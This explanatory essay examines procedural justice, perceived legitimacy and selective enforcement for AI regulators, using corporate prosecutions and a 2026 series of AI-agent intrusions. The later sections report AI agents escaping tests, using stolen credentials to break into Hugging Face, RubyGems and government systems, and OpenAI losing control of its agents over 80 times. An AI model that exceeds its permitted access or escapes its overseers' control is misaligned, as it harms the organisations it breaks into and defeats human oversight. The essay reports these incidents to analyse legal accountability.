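# Procedural justice and the public legitimacy of AI regulators

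## What procedural justice, legitimacy and selective enforcement mean

Procedural justice is how fairly an authority makes decisions and treats people, as distinct from how fair the result is. Psychologists and criminologists have studied it in police forces, courts, prisons and tax offices, largely because people who think an authority acts fairly are more likely to say they should obey it. Governments have now begun to enforce laws on the companies that build artificial intelligence. Some of these companies are among the richest in the world, and many people suspect that they get gentler treatment than others. That suspicion might weaken public consent to AI regulation.

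A person who breaks into a company's servers can expect prosecution. The CyberWire reported that Connor Riley Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty in the United States to his part in a 2024 campaign against customers of the data company Snowflake, a plea that carried at least two years in prison. He and his partners used stolen credentials to get into at least 165 customer environments and collected about $2.5 million in ransom. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own systems. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the FBI had announced no investigation by late September, and *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to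 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported on 13 October that nobody had filed criminal charges. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), but a lawsuit of this kind cannot lead to a prison sentence.

### Fair procedures and fair results

Suppose a driver contests a parking ticket, saying the meter had jammed. An official checks the meter, finds that it works, and sends a polite letter explaining why the fine stands. The driver has lost, but the procedure was fair. *Distributive justice* is the fairness of who gets which benefits, burdens or penalties. If another driver overstayed by just as long and paid a quarter as much, the first driver has a distributive complaint, even though the official handled the appeal fairly.

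*Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021) reviews the psychological research, much of it by Tom Tyler, and reports that fair treatment can matter to people as much as whether they won or whether they deserved to win. People mostly judge a procedure by whether the authority treats them with respect, seems trustworthy, stays neutral between people and gives them a chance to speak.

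Fair outcomes matter more in some settings than in others. Bottoms and Tankebe (2012), in *Beyond Procedural Justice*, point out that prisoners care a good deal about them, because news of most incidents travels through the whole prison and everyone can compare outcomes. Neighbourhood policing is usually less visible. Enforcement against a handful of famous AI companies looks more like the prison, since each big case makes the news, so good procedure alone may not satisfy the public.

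Philosophers disagree about why procedure should matter. On the instrumental view, which Meyerson and colleagues attribute to Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls among others, a hearing is valuable because it guards against wrong decisions. Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron hold instead that a hearing respects the accused as someone who can reason and explain, so an authority owes them a hearing even when guilt is certain. The instrumental argument applies easily to a corporation, but the second seems harder to apply because a corporation lacks the dignity of a reasoning person, although its employees have it.

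### Legitimacy in people's eyes and in fact

*Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. *Normative legitimacy* is whether the authority deserves that belief by moral or legal standards. An authority can have either one without the other. For example, drivers may willingly pay a fine to a charming impostor in a parking warden's uniform, yet reject the authority of a properly appointed warden who never makes a mistake.

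Social scientists measure descriptive legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this concept to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that belief in an order's legitimacy makes the order more stable than self-interest or habit would. Philosophers study normative legitimacy, which is not quite the same as justice. For Rawls, an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, because legitimacy is the weaker demand.

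A survey of perceived legitimacy cannot settle whether a regulator is acting rightly. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, say that legitimacy in the measured sense implies only that the public acquiesces, and that governments have often won support for morally dubious practices. An AI regulator that concealed its lenient decisions might keep its ratings high while deserving them less. A fall in perceived legitimacy may also be an accurate response to bad conduct, in which case the remedy is to change the conduct.

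The political theorist David Beetham proposed a framework that falls between the two concepts, and Bottoms and Tankebe adopt it. Beetham considers power legitimate when those who hold it follow the rules, when beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and when people express consent through acts such as voting. Each condition can fail separately. A prosecutor who leaves an AI company alone because the statute does not cover its conduct has followed the rules. But if the public firmly believes that the same damage should bring the same consequences whoever causes it, shared beliefs do not justify those rules, and Beetham would call this a legitimacy deficit. Much of the anger over the 2026 intrusions may reflect such a deficit, which obeying the law more carefully would not fix.

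### When enforcement is selective

*Selective enforcement* means pursuing some breaches but not others that are alike in the respects the law treats as relevant. Suppose a parking warden tickets every delivery van on a yellow line but ignores councillors' cars on the same line. Each ticket is correct on its own, so the complaint is about the tickets the warden didn't write, which is harder to prove than an ordinary complaint about a wrong decision. The complaint is procedural because the warden was not neutral, and distributive because the van drivers bear all the fines.

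An authority can leave some cases alone without enforcing selectively in this sense. No authority pursues every breach, and prosecutors and regulators regularly decide not to bring a case, which lawyers call a *declination*. An ambulance on the yellow line is a different case from the vans, so the argument is nearly always about which cases are alike.

The dispute over whether the AI intrusions are comparable to ordinary hacking is about intent. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, wrote that a human who *knowingly* exploited an unknown vulnerability to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) found no human at the companies who had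 directed or even suggested the break-ins. Moucka, who extorted victims on purpose, is therefore a poor comparison. A much better one would be a hobbyist or a small start-up whose AI agent broke into someone's servers during a test, without instructions. If prosecutors charged a defendant like that but not OpenAI, the accusation of selective enforcement would be strong. The contrast with ordinary hackers, though striking, does not establish selective enforcement by itself.

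### Four kinds of public consent

Political philosophers have long tied legitimacy to consent. John Locke held that nobody could come under another's political power without it, and allowed that consent might be tacit. For a question about evidence, "public consent" is too coarse, because it covers four things that a researcher would measure in different ways:

- support for having rules at all
- trust in the body that enforces them
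- acceptance of its decisions, including the unwelcome ones
- willingness to comply with the rules or to bear their costs

Support, trust, acceptance and compliance can occur without one another. A driver in the town may support parking limits but not trust the warden, believing that he takes bribes. The same driver may not accept a particular ticket as just, but still comply by paying it because the fine doubles after a month.

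Real cases are similarly mixed. Levi and colleagues recount that in the 1970s Australian workers protested against a tax system that made evasion easy for the well-off. The state withheld the workers' own tax from their pay, so they had less opportunity to evade it themselves. In Tanzania and Uganda, most people thought certain levies grossly unjust, and widespread evasion and resistance followed. The grievances were fairly similar, and how people responded probably depended partly on what they were able to do. Under apartheid, many black South Africans took civil-liberties claims to the courts of a system they regarded as deeply immoral. Bottoms and Tankebe cite research arguing that this gave the courts, though not the system, some legitimacy.

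Support for AI regulation and trust in those who enforce it could move in opposite directions. Someone who concludes that OpenAI got away with a crime may trust prosecutors less but want stricter laws more. A poll that measures only support for regulation would count this person as a supporter and would not record the loss of trust.

### Who enforces the rules, and whose consent they need

Trust in an enforcer also depends on which enforcer people have in mind. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, while national authorities enforce most of the other rules.

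The United States has no single AI regulator. Justice Department prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Some of the experts CyberScoop interviewed said the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could investigate and fine developers if it treated unauthorised hacks by AI agents as such a practice. State attorneys general can investigate and sue, as California's has done. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states pressing OpenAI for answers about the Hugging Face breach. A company may therefore avoid action by one body but face it from another, and an onlooker who hears about only one of them will get the wrong impression.

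All of these bodies have at least two audiences. Bottoms and Tankebe make this point about prison officials, who need recognition from both prisoners and the general public, two groups that want very different things. An AI regulator's audiences are the public and the firms it regulates.

The firms' consent matters because they hold most of the evidence. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, the state had legal power over the company but little practical cooperation from it. Yet a regulator can also concede too much to get cooperation. Bottoms and Tankebe describe how paramilitary inmates of the Maze prison in Northern Ireland won one concession after another from officials in the 1980s and 1990s, partly through wider political developments and partly through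 steady pressure on staff. Prison researchers therefore distinguish *good* relationships between officers and inmates, which are friendly, from *right* ones, in which the officers also enforce the rules. AI companies have different means of pressure, chiefly expertise and control of information, but the same distinction applies to their relationships with regulators, so an industry's satisfaction with its regulator is weak evidence that the regulator is fair.

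Most studies of procedural justice concern people who were stopped by an officer or judged by a court. In AI enforcement, the authority deals with the company and gives it a hearing, while the public watches. Members of the public have no chance to speak and no direct dealings with the authority, so they will probably judge it mainly by whether it seems neutral. Ordinary people also have few AI rules to follow, since the main duties fall on developers and on organisations that use AI. For the public, willingness to comply mostly means willingness to accept burdens, such as paying for inspectors or waiting longer for a product. Applying findings about motorists and taxpayers to AI regulation therefore requires some care.

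### From gentle treatment to lost consent

The worry about lenient enforcement rests on a causal chain in which each step is plausible but may not happen. An authority treats some offenders more gently than others who are alike in the relevant respects. People notice this, judge it unfair, and come to believe that the authority has less right to decide. They then withdraw consent in one or more of its four forms.

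Moucka and OpenAI may not have been treated unequally. If their cases differ in law because of intent, the law requires handling them differently, and the complaint is about the law itself.

People can also miss favouritism that exists or see it where there is none. A quiet favour to a company may never come to light. Investigators often work in silence, so the absence of an announced FBI investigation does not prove that there was none. People can also perceive favouritism before any authority has acted. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* declared within days of OpenAI's disclosure that humans "would go to prison for that", when prosecutors had had little time to decide anything. The later steps of the chain could follow from such a belief even if it were false.

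People who notice a difference in enforcement may still think it justified. *Risk-based enforcement* directs limited inspections and penalties to where harm is most likely or most serious, and few diners object when inspectors visit the dirtiest restaurants most often. But people may see enforcement as unfair even when there is a good reason for it. In 1981 the London police ran an intensive stop-and-search operation in Brixton to reduce street crime. The stops fell disproportionately on young black men, relations were already bad, and the community saw the operation as clearly biased. Lord Scarman, the judge who reported on the disorders that year, concluded that enforcing the law can itself divide a tense community. A regulator's decision that passes without comment in a country that trusts its officials might cause outrage in a country that doesn't.

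People who judge a decision unfair do not necessarily see the institution as less legitimate either. They may blame one official, or a legislature that left a hacking law from 1986 unrevised, and still recognise the prosecutor's right to decide. Levi (2019) argues that fair procedures and reliable public services do not always explain differences in how legitimate people think their government is. People also need justifications for government that they accept. A regulator might keep its legitimacy despite a good deal of perceived unfairness if those justifications are strong, but may gain little from even impeccable procedure if they are missing.

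The step from belief to conduct is perhaps the least certain. Levi and colleagues drew on interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries in 2005 and found considerable evidence that those who saw government as fair and trustworthy were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. But the interviews recorded only what people said about obeying, not whether they obeyed. For policing, the review *Research on police legitimacy* calls the evidence linking attitudes to behaviour weak. People also obey from habit, from fear of a fine, or because they see no alternative, and none of these motives requires respect for the authority. Perceived leniency can also lead to disobedience through *conditional cooperation*, which means obeying a rule or contributing only if enough others are seen to do so. Someone who cooperates on those terms might stop after seeing a rich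 company escape punishment, while still believing that the regulator has the right to decide.

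## Why regulators treat firms differently, and when that is fair

A regulator may treat two companies differently because the law requires it, because it is short of staff, because it needs one of them, or because a politician dislikes the other. Some of these reasons are good. Several work against large companies, so rich firms do not always get gentler treatment.

### Extra duties for the largest developers

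The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The model's maker must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Makers of smaller general-purpose models have far fewer duties, mainly to provide documentation and adopt a copyright policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 after the governor and legislature agreed on amendments, makes a similar distinction.

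Models that take more computing power to train tend to be more capable, and rich companies can more easily afford to comply with rules. Identical rules can also burden small firms more heavily. An op-ed in Fortune (2025) put the cost of complying with US regulations at $50,100 per employee for small manufacturers and $24,800 for large corporations. Thresholds based on computing power are still a rough measure, because a developer that trains efficiently may stay below the threshold with a model as dangerous as one above it.

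The extra duties may be lighter than they look. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in a guide to SB 53 that the law sets no minimum safety standards. A large developer that assesses the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally must send California's emergency services office a summary, but not the assessment itself. It must report only incidents that caused death or injury or materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI thinks that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the company's best-known failure of 2026, probably fell short of that threshold. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the breach to California, even though it has many more duties under SB 53 than a start-up does.

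### Too few staff and too little information

Under risk-based enforcement, regulators should also send more inspectors to large firms. Suppose a start-up's chatbot has 10,000 users and a one-in-ten chance of a harmful fault, while a large developer's has 100 million users and a one-in-a-hundred chance. If a fault harms every user, the expected number of people harmed is 1,000 for the start-up and a million for the large developer. Although the large developer is more careful, inspecting it is a better use of time unless the inspection takes a thousand times as many hours.

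But an agency that counts closed cases rather than harm prevented will drift towards easy targets. In 2019 Charles Rettig, then head of the US tax agency, told Congress that auditing low-income workers who claimed a particular tax credit was the most efficient use of his available staff. Junior employees could do those audits by post, whereas auditing the wealthy took experienced examiners, who were scarce, so the agency could favour the rich without anyone deciding to.

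AI regulators are short of information as well as staff. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes lawmakers who lack expertise and turn to the firms they mean to regulate for it. LawAI likewise expects a company's technical staff to know far better than the state when the company has done a risk assessment it must report. A start-up may keep as much information secret, but it has fewer lawyers to defend that secrecy.

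Officials may also go easy on the powerful because they expect retaliation. In *Biased Bureaucracy*, Lagunes describes a 2006 experiment in Mexico City in which he and two colleagues hired four men, some visibly well-off and others visibly poor, to commit minor traffic offences in front of the police. Officers were more likely to demand a bribe from the poor drivers, though they asked the rich ones for larger sums. In interviews, most officers said that richer people had better connections, so even a deserved ticket might later hurt the officer. Rich drivers could benefit from this fear without threatening anyone. Four drivers make a small sample, and traffic police who take bribes are very different from an AI regulator, but the officers' reasoning would make sense to any official whose career a company could damage.

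Lagunes and another colleague then sent information requests to more than 200 Mexican federal bodies under two invented identities, one middle-class and one wealthy and well connected. Both identities got replies equally often and equally fast. Lagunes favours the explanation that the online system was impersonal, so officials could not easily tell which requesters were influential. An AI regulator can seldom copy this, because it cannot investigate a firm such as OpenAI without knowing which firm it is.

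### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes the best-known case for treating firms differently. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator advises and persuades. If the firm doesn't put things right, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, then criminal charges, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm reforms, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, because persuasion costs little and firms know that the penalties will get harsher if they don't comply.

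The argument draws on game theory. A company can comply or evade, and a regulator can be flexible or strict. Both do better when the company complies under flexible oversight than when it evades under strict oversight, since the company avoids fines and the regulator saves effort. But in a single encounter, the company would be tempted to exploit a flexible regulator, and the regulator to punish a company that had owned up. Repeated dealings change these incentives, since the regulator can start out flexible, turn strict after an evasion, and relent once the company complies. Suppose evading saves the company $3 million once, and strict oversight then costs it $1 million a year. Evasion pays if the company expects to deal with the regulator for two more years, but not if it expects ten. The strategy fails if the regulator cannot detect the evasion, a serious weakness where companies hold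 most of the evidence.

Responsive regulation justifies some treatment that looks unequal to outsiders. If two developers each fail to report an incident, the regulator might fine the one that has already ignored two warnings and send a letter to the one with a clean record. Their different records justify the different responses, but a newspaper reader who knows only about the fine and the letter cannot see that. Size is irrelevant, so a start-up that cooperates should get the same letter as a large company that does.

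Starting with persuasion is less attractive where a first offence could be a disaster, and Braithwaite has treated it as a presumption that a grave case can override. A large company may also find it easier to look cooperative, because it can pay a department to answer the regulator's letters promptly and politely. A regulator that gets on well with a firm may end up serving that firm's interests. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to the information the regulator has, a place in the negotiations and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

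The pyramid also needs severe sanctions at the top that the regulator can credibly use. California's are limited, because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe the heaviest duties. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict the model or order it off the market. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator is almost powerless if its only penalties are too drastic to use. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with large corporations.

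### Too big to jail

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 28,000 employees in the United States, when federal prosecutors indicted it in March 2002. They accused it of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed. Clients had already begun to leave when a jury convicted the firm in June. A convicted firm could not audit public companies, and Andersen gave up that work in August. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

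Prosecutors used negotiated settlements more often afterwards. In a *deferred prosecution agreement*, the prosecutor files criminal charges but suspends them while the company pays a penalty and reforms, then drops the charges if the company keeps its promises. In a *non-prosecution agreement*, the prosecutor doesn't file charges at all.

Prosecutors gave the bank HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012 and charged no individuals. Drug traffickers in Mexico and Colombia had laundered at least $881 million through HSBC's American business, and the bank had also handled payments that broke US sanctions. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion, paid $665 million in civil penalties, and accepted an outside monitor for five years. The total of about $1.92 billion was then a record, though it came to only about five weeks of the bank's pre-tax profit.

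The Justice Department's formal reasons were that HSBC had cooperated, replaced its senior managers, taken back bonuses and spent heavily on compliance. Any company could in principle earn leniency that way. But Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's criminal division, also said that if HSBC had been criminally charged, it would almost certainly have lost its US banking licence and the banking system would have been destabilised. Eric Holder, the attorney general, told senators three months later that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. In 2016 the Republican staff of a House committee reported that the department's own money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecution and its leaders had overruled them. The staff also reported that British officials had warned US officials about the risk to financial stability.

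In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett compared more than 2,000 corporate convictions with 255 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2012. The convicted companies were mostly small, while large public companies were far more common among those that got agreements. In about two-thirds of the agreements, prosecutors charged no employees. This pattern may reflect favouritism, but it could also arise because large companies cooperated more or committed offences that were harder to prove. The data also leave out cases that prosecutors quietly dropped, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

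The fear of another Andersen may have been exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because prosecutors had presumably avoided convicting the companies they thought most fragile, but it does suggest that many large companies could survive a conviction. Garrett's finding on individuals is perhaps more damaging to the policy, since charging a guilty executive would not bring down a bank.

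Governments have come to depend on a few AI companies, though the financial system does not yet depend on any. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in April 2026 the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying its newer model, Mythos. A regulator that ordered such a model off the market would disrupt its own government, so it would have a reason to settle instead, much as the Justice Department did with HSBC. Each settlement might be justified, but companies could still learn that it is safer to be indispensable.

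### Who wants the rules, and why

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control over the body meant to regulate it. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which oversaw American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. The economist George Stigler argued more broadly that industries acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. On his view, a company that asks for rules deserves more suspicion than one that resists them.

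The large AI developers faced this charge in 2026. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, had again accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear of AI to pursue regulatory capture. The accusation spread in September, after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and more regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. As Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic was by then winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that stricter regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thought "capture" was too generous a word because big business had originated the regulations.

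Critics on the left were just as suspicious but wanted something else. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for thinking that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. The labs had also asked for an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, which Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed as "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

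Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that the most common mechanisms of capture were shaping the public debate and evading existing law on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. Companies and governments most often justified this by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it means red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. This kind of capture has little to do with asking for rules and produces weak rules and lenient enforcement, whereas Sacks was warning about strict rules that keep rivals out. Some people who complain of capture therefore want less regulation, while others want more regulation by more independent officials.

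Amodei replied in a post on X, archived by the newsletter The Code, that people who equate regulation with capture underrate how far fair institutions can spread power. He argued that the courts may seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice. He added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Lawfare similarly describes him as repeatedly urging legislators to spare small companies that are not working at the frontier.

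The size thresholds in SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it passed, count in his favour, because a company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them. Still, a rule that slows every leading company equally may preserve the lead of whichever is ahead, and it will bind a fast-growing challenger once it crosses the threshold. Anthropic also gave up little by supporting SB 53 if the law requires as little as LawAI suggests. Neither side can prove its case from motives, since a company may both sincerely fear its own technology and profit from the rules it proposes. It is more useful to ask whom a rule will burden and whether the companies controlled its wording.

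### A company out of favour

A few months before Sacks's complaint, the administration he had advised was trying to drive Anthropic out of government work. Anthropic's contracts with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department had accepted such limits for about two years and had given the company a top-secret clearance. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. On 26 February, Anthropic refused the term.

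The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do business with it. Formal decisions followed on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

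Each law led to its own court case, and the results conflict. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She set aside the label that rested on a 2010 statute about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage military systems, and blocked the wider bans. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and denied it a hearing beforehand. The whole official rationale was a four-page memorandum, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic about the contract on 4 March, the day after the formal decision, and said "I think we are very close here".

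The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. This label rested on a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working. The majority held that the person's motives are irrelevant, and that Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour when training each new version. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It also excused the lack of a prior hearing, because the department had needed to act quickly and Anthropic had been able to respond later. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

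Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the two laws, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 statute. The two courts do disagree about why the government acted, but both accept that the department may buy its AI elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case.

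Whatever the courts decide, the process was poor by the standards people use to judge fairness. Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the formal decision existed and added, "This decision is final." When Anthropic later got a chance to respond, it had to persuade someone who had publicly ruled out changing his mind. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members now feared similar treatment without any findings or process. The dispute is about buying software rather than enforcing AI law, but a company deciding how frank to be with a regulator would have reason to consider it.

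### Telling priority from favouritism

Outsiders can seldom establish an official's motives. Three questions, asked in order, do most of the work without them:

1. Are the cases alike in harm, intent and evidence?
2. Did the authority state its criterion beforehand?
3. Would it apply the same criterion to a small firm?

Many accusations of unequal treatment fail because the cases being compared are not alike. OpenAI's intrusion, for example, differs from an extortionist's hacking in intent. Differences in evidence need more careful judgement than differences in harm or intent. A prosecutor may fairly drop a case that is too weak to win, but a company should not benefit if the case is weak because it withheld its records.

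If the cases are alike, or the difference between them is in dispute, it matters whether the authority set its criterion before it decided, because it can invent a reason afterwards to fit any decision. HSBC's treatment meets this test fairly well, since the Justice Department had told prosecutors since 1999 to consider the harm that charging a company might do to innocent people. Anthropic's treatment meets it only in part. Hegseth had announced the "any lawful use" term in January for all AI suppliers, so refusing to buy from a company that rejected it was predictable. But he first threatened the supply-chain label at a meeting on 24 February, three days before he imposed it. The appeals court's majority would answer that the 2018 law already supplied the criterion, though Anthropic could hardly have guessed that the law covered an openly stated contract term.

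HSBC's settlement does worst on the last question. A small bank could also have cooperated and replaced its managers, but it could not have argued that its collapse would destabilize the banking system. Although that criterion is worded neutrally, only a very large bank can benefit from it. Risk-based inspection passes if the regulator would also inspect a start-up with a dangerous model, and the enforcement pyramid passes if small firms actually get the same first warning as large ones.

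For a company out of favour, the test is whether the authority would have done the same to a company it liked. Lin's findings imply that the Defense Department would not have, and the appeals court's imply that it would. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so there is no direct comparison.

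## How authorities responded when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems

The AI intrusions of 2026 are harder to judge than HSBC's settlement, because the companies hold most of the evidence and several authorities were still deciding what to do in early December.

### Who was hacked, and when the companies knew

In the earliest known intrusions, in May, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, took over an abandoned German wiki and flooded RubyGems, a registry of shared code. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes hundreds of uploaded packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who found nearly 20,000 of the agents' posts on the wiki and suggested that the company knew about the activity by June. OpenAI disclosed neither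 incident until outside researchers uncovered them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The Wall Street Journal reported this in mid-September (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*).

OpenAI had some warning before the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to a letter to the company from Greg Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, its agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. The tests continued after both alerts. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says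 it found out only when Hugging Face contacted it days afterwards. It told the public on 21 July.

Anthropic then said its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests, and by late September it had disclosed four incidents. Meta also disclosed a test in which its model hacked another company, which it blamed on a "misconfiguration". At the end of September, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also entered Australian government systems. LawAI mentions a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

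According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An agent that is out of control does not always hack someone, but with so many cases it is hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as isolated.

Much of this chronology depends on what OpenAI chose to release. The company brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Casar complained that the groups had six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which began a month after the first breach. OpenAI also kept the final say over what the groups published.

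### What prosecutors would have to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains several offences. The one that fits the Hugging Face attack most naturally is obtaining information from a computer without permission. Prosecutors must prove four things:

1. The defendant accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access they had.
2. The defendant did so intentionally.
3. The defendant obtained information as a result.
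4. The computer was a "protected" one, a term that covers nearly every machine connected to the internet.

Prosecutors could probably prove three of these elements with little trouble. Hugging Face's servers are on the internet, the agents had no permission to enter them, and they went in to get information for their task. Intent is the obstacle, because Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the relevant facts at the time of the access. If OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face days later, that knowledge would not meet the requirement.

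Carelessness is not enough either, because the act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they entered it intentionally. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", but a prosecutor using this act would still have to show that the company meant to get in.

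The first well-known case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows why intent to gain access matters. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the act required him to have intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. Morris had designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

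On 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked a Senate subcommittee to take the long reports on what happened at OpenAI and replace the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". According to CyberScoop, he said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The substitution is powerful because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, and treats the employee's intent as the company's. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so even if it "intended" to break in, the law has no settled way to attribute that intent to anyone. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that doing so would be "pretty hard". 葉 (2026) reported in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an article for a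 Taiwanese news site, that Ohm himself thinks current law makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible where no human intended the crime. His comparison therefore identifies a gap in the law but does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

Lawyers disagree about whether repeated intrusions by a company's AI agents would justify charges under the act. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told CyberScoop that he would not consider charges under the act "as the statute exists today". Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company whose agents broke into another organisation's systems could plead ignorance. Kajunju argues that after a second, third or fourth intrusion, everyone knows what the agents can do, so letting it happen again looks like a knowing act.

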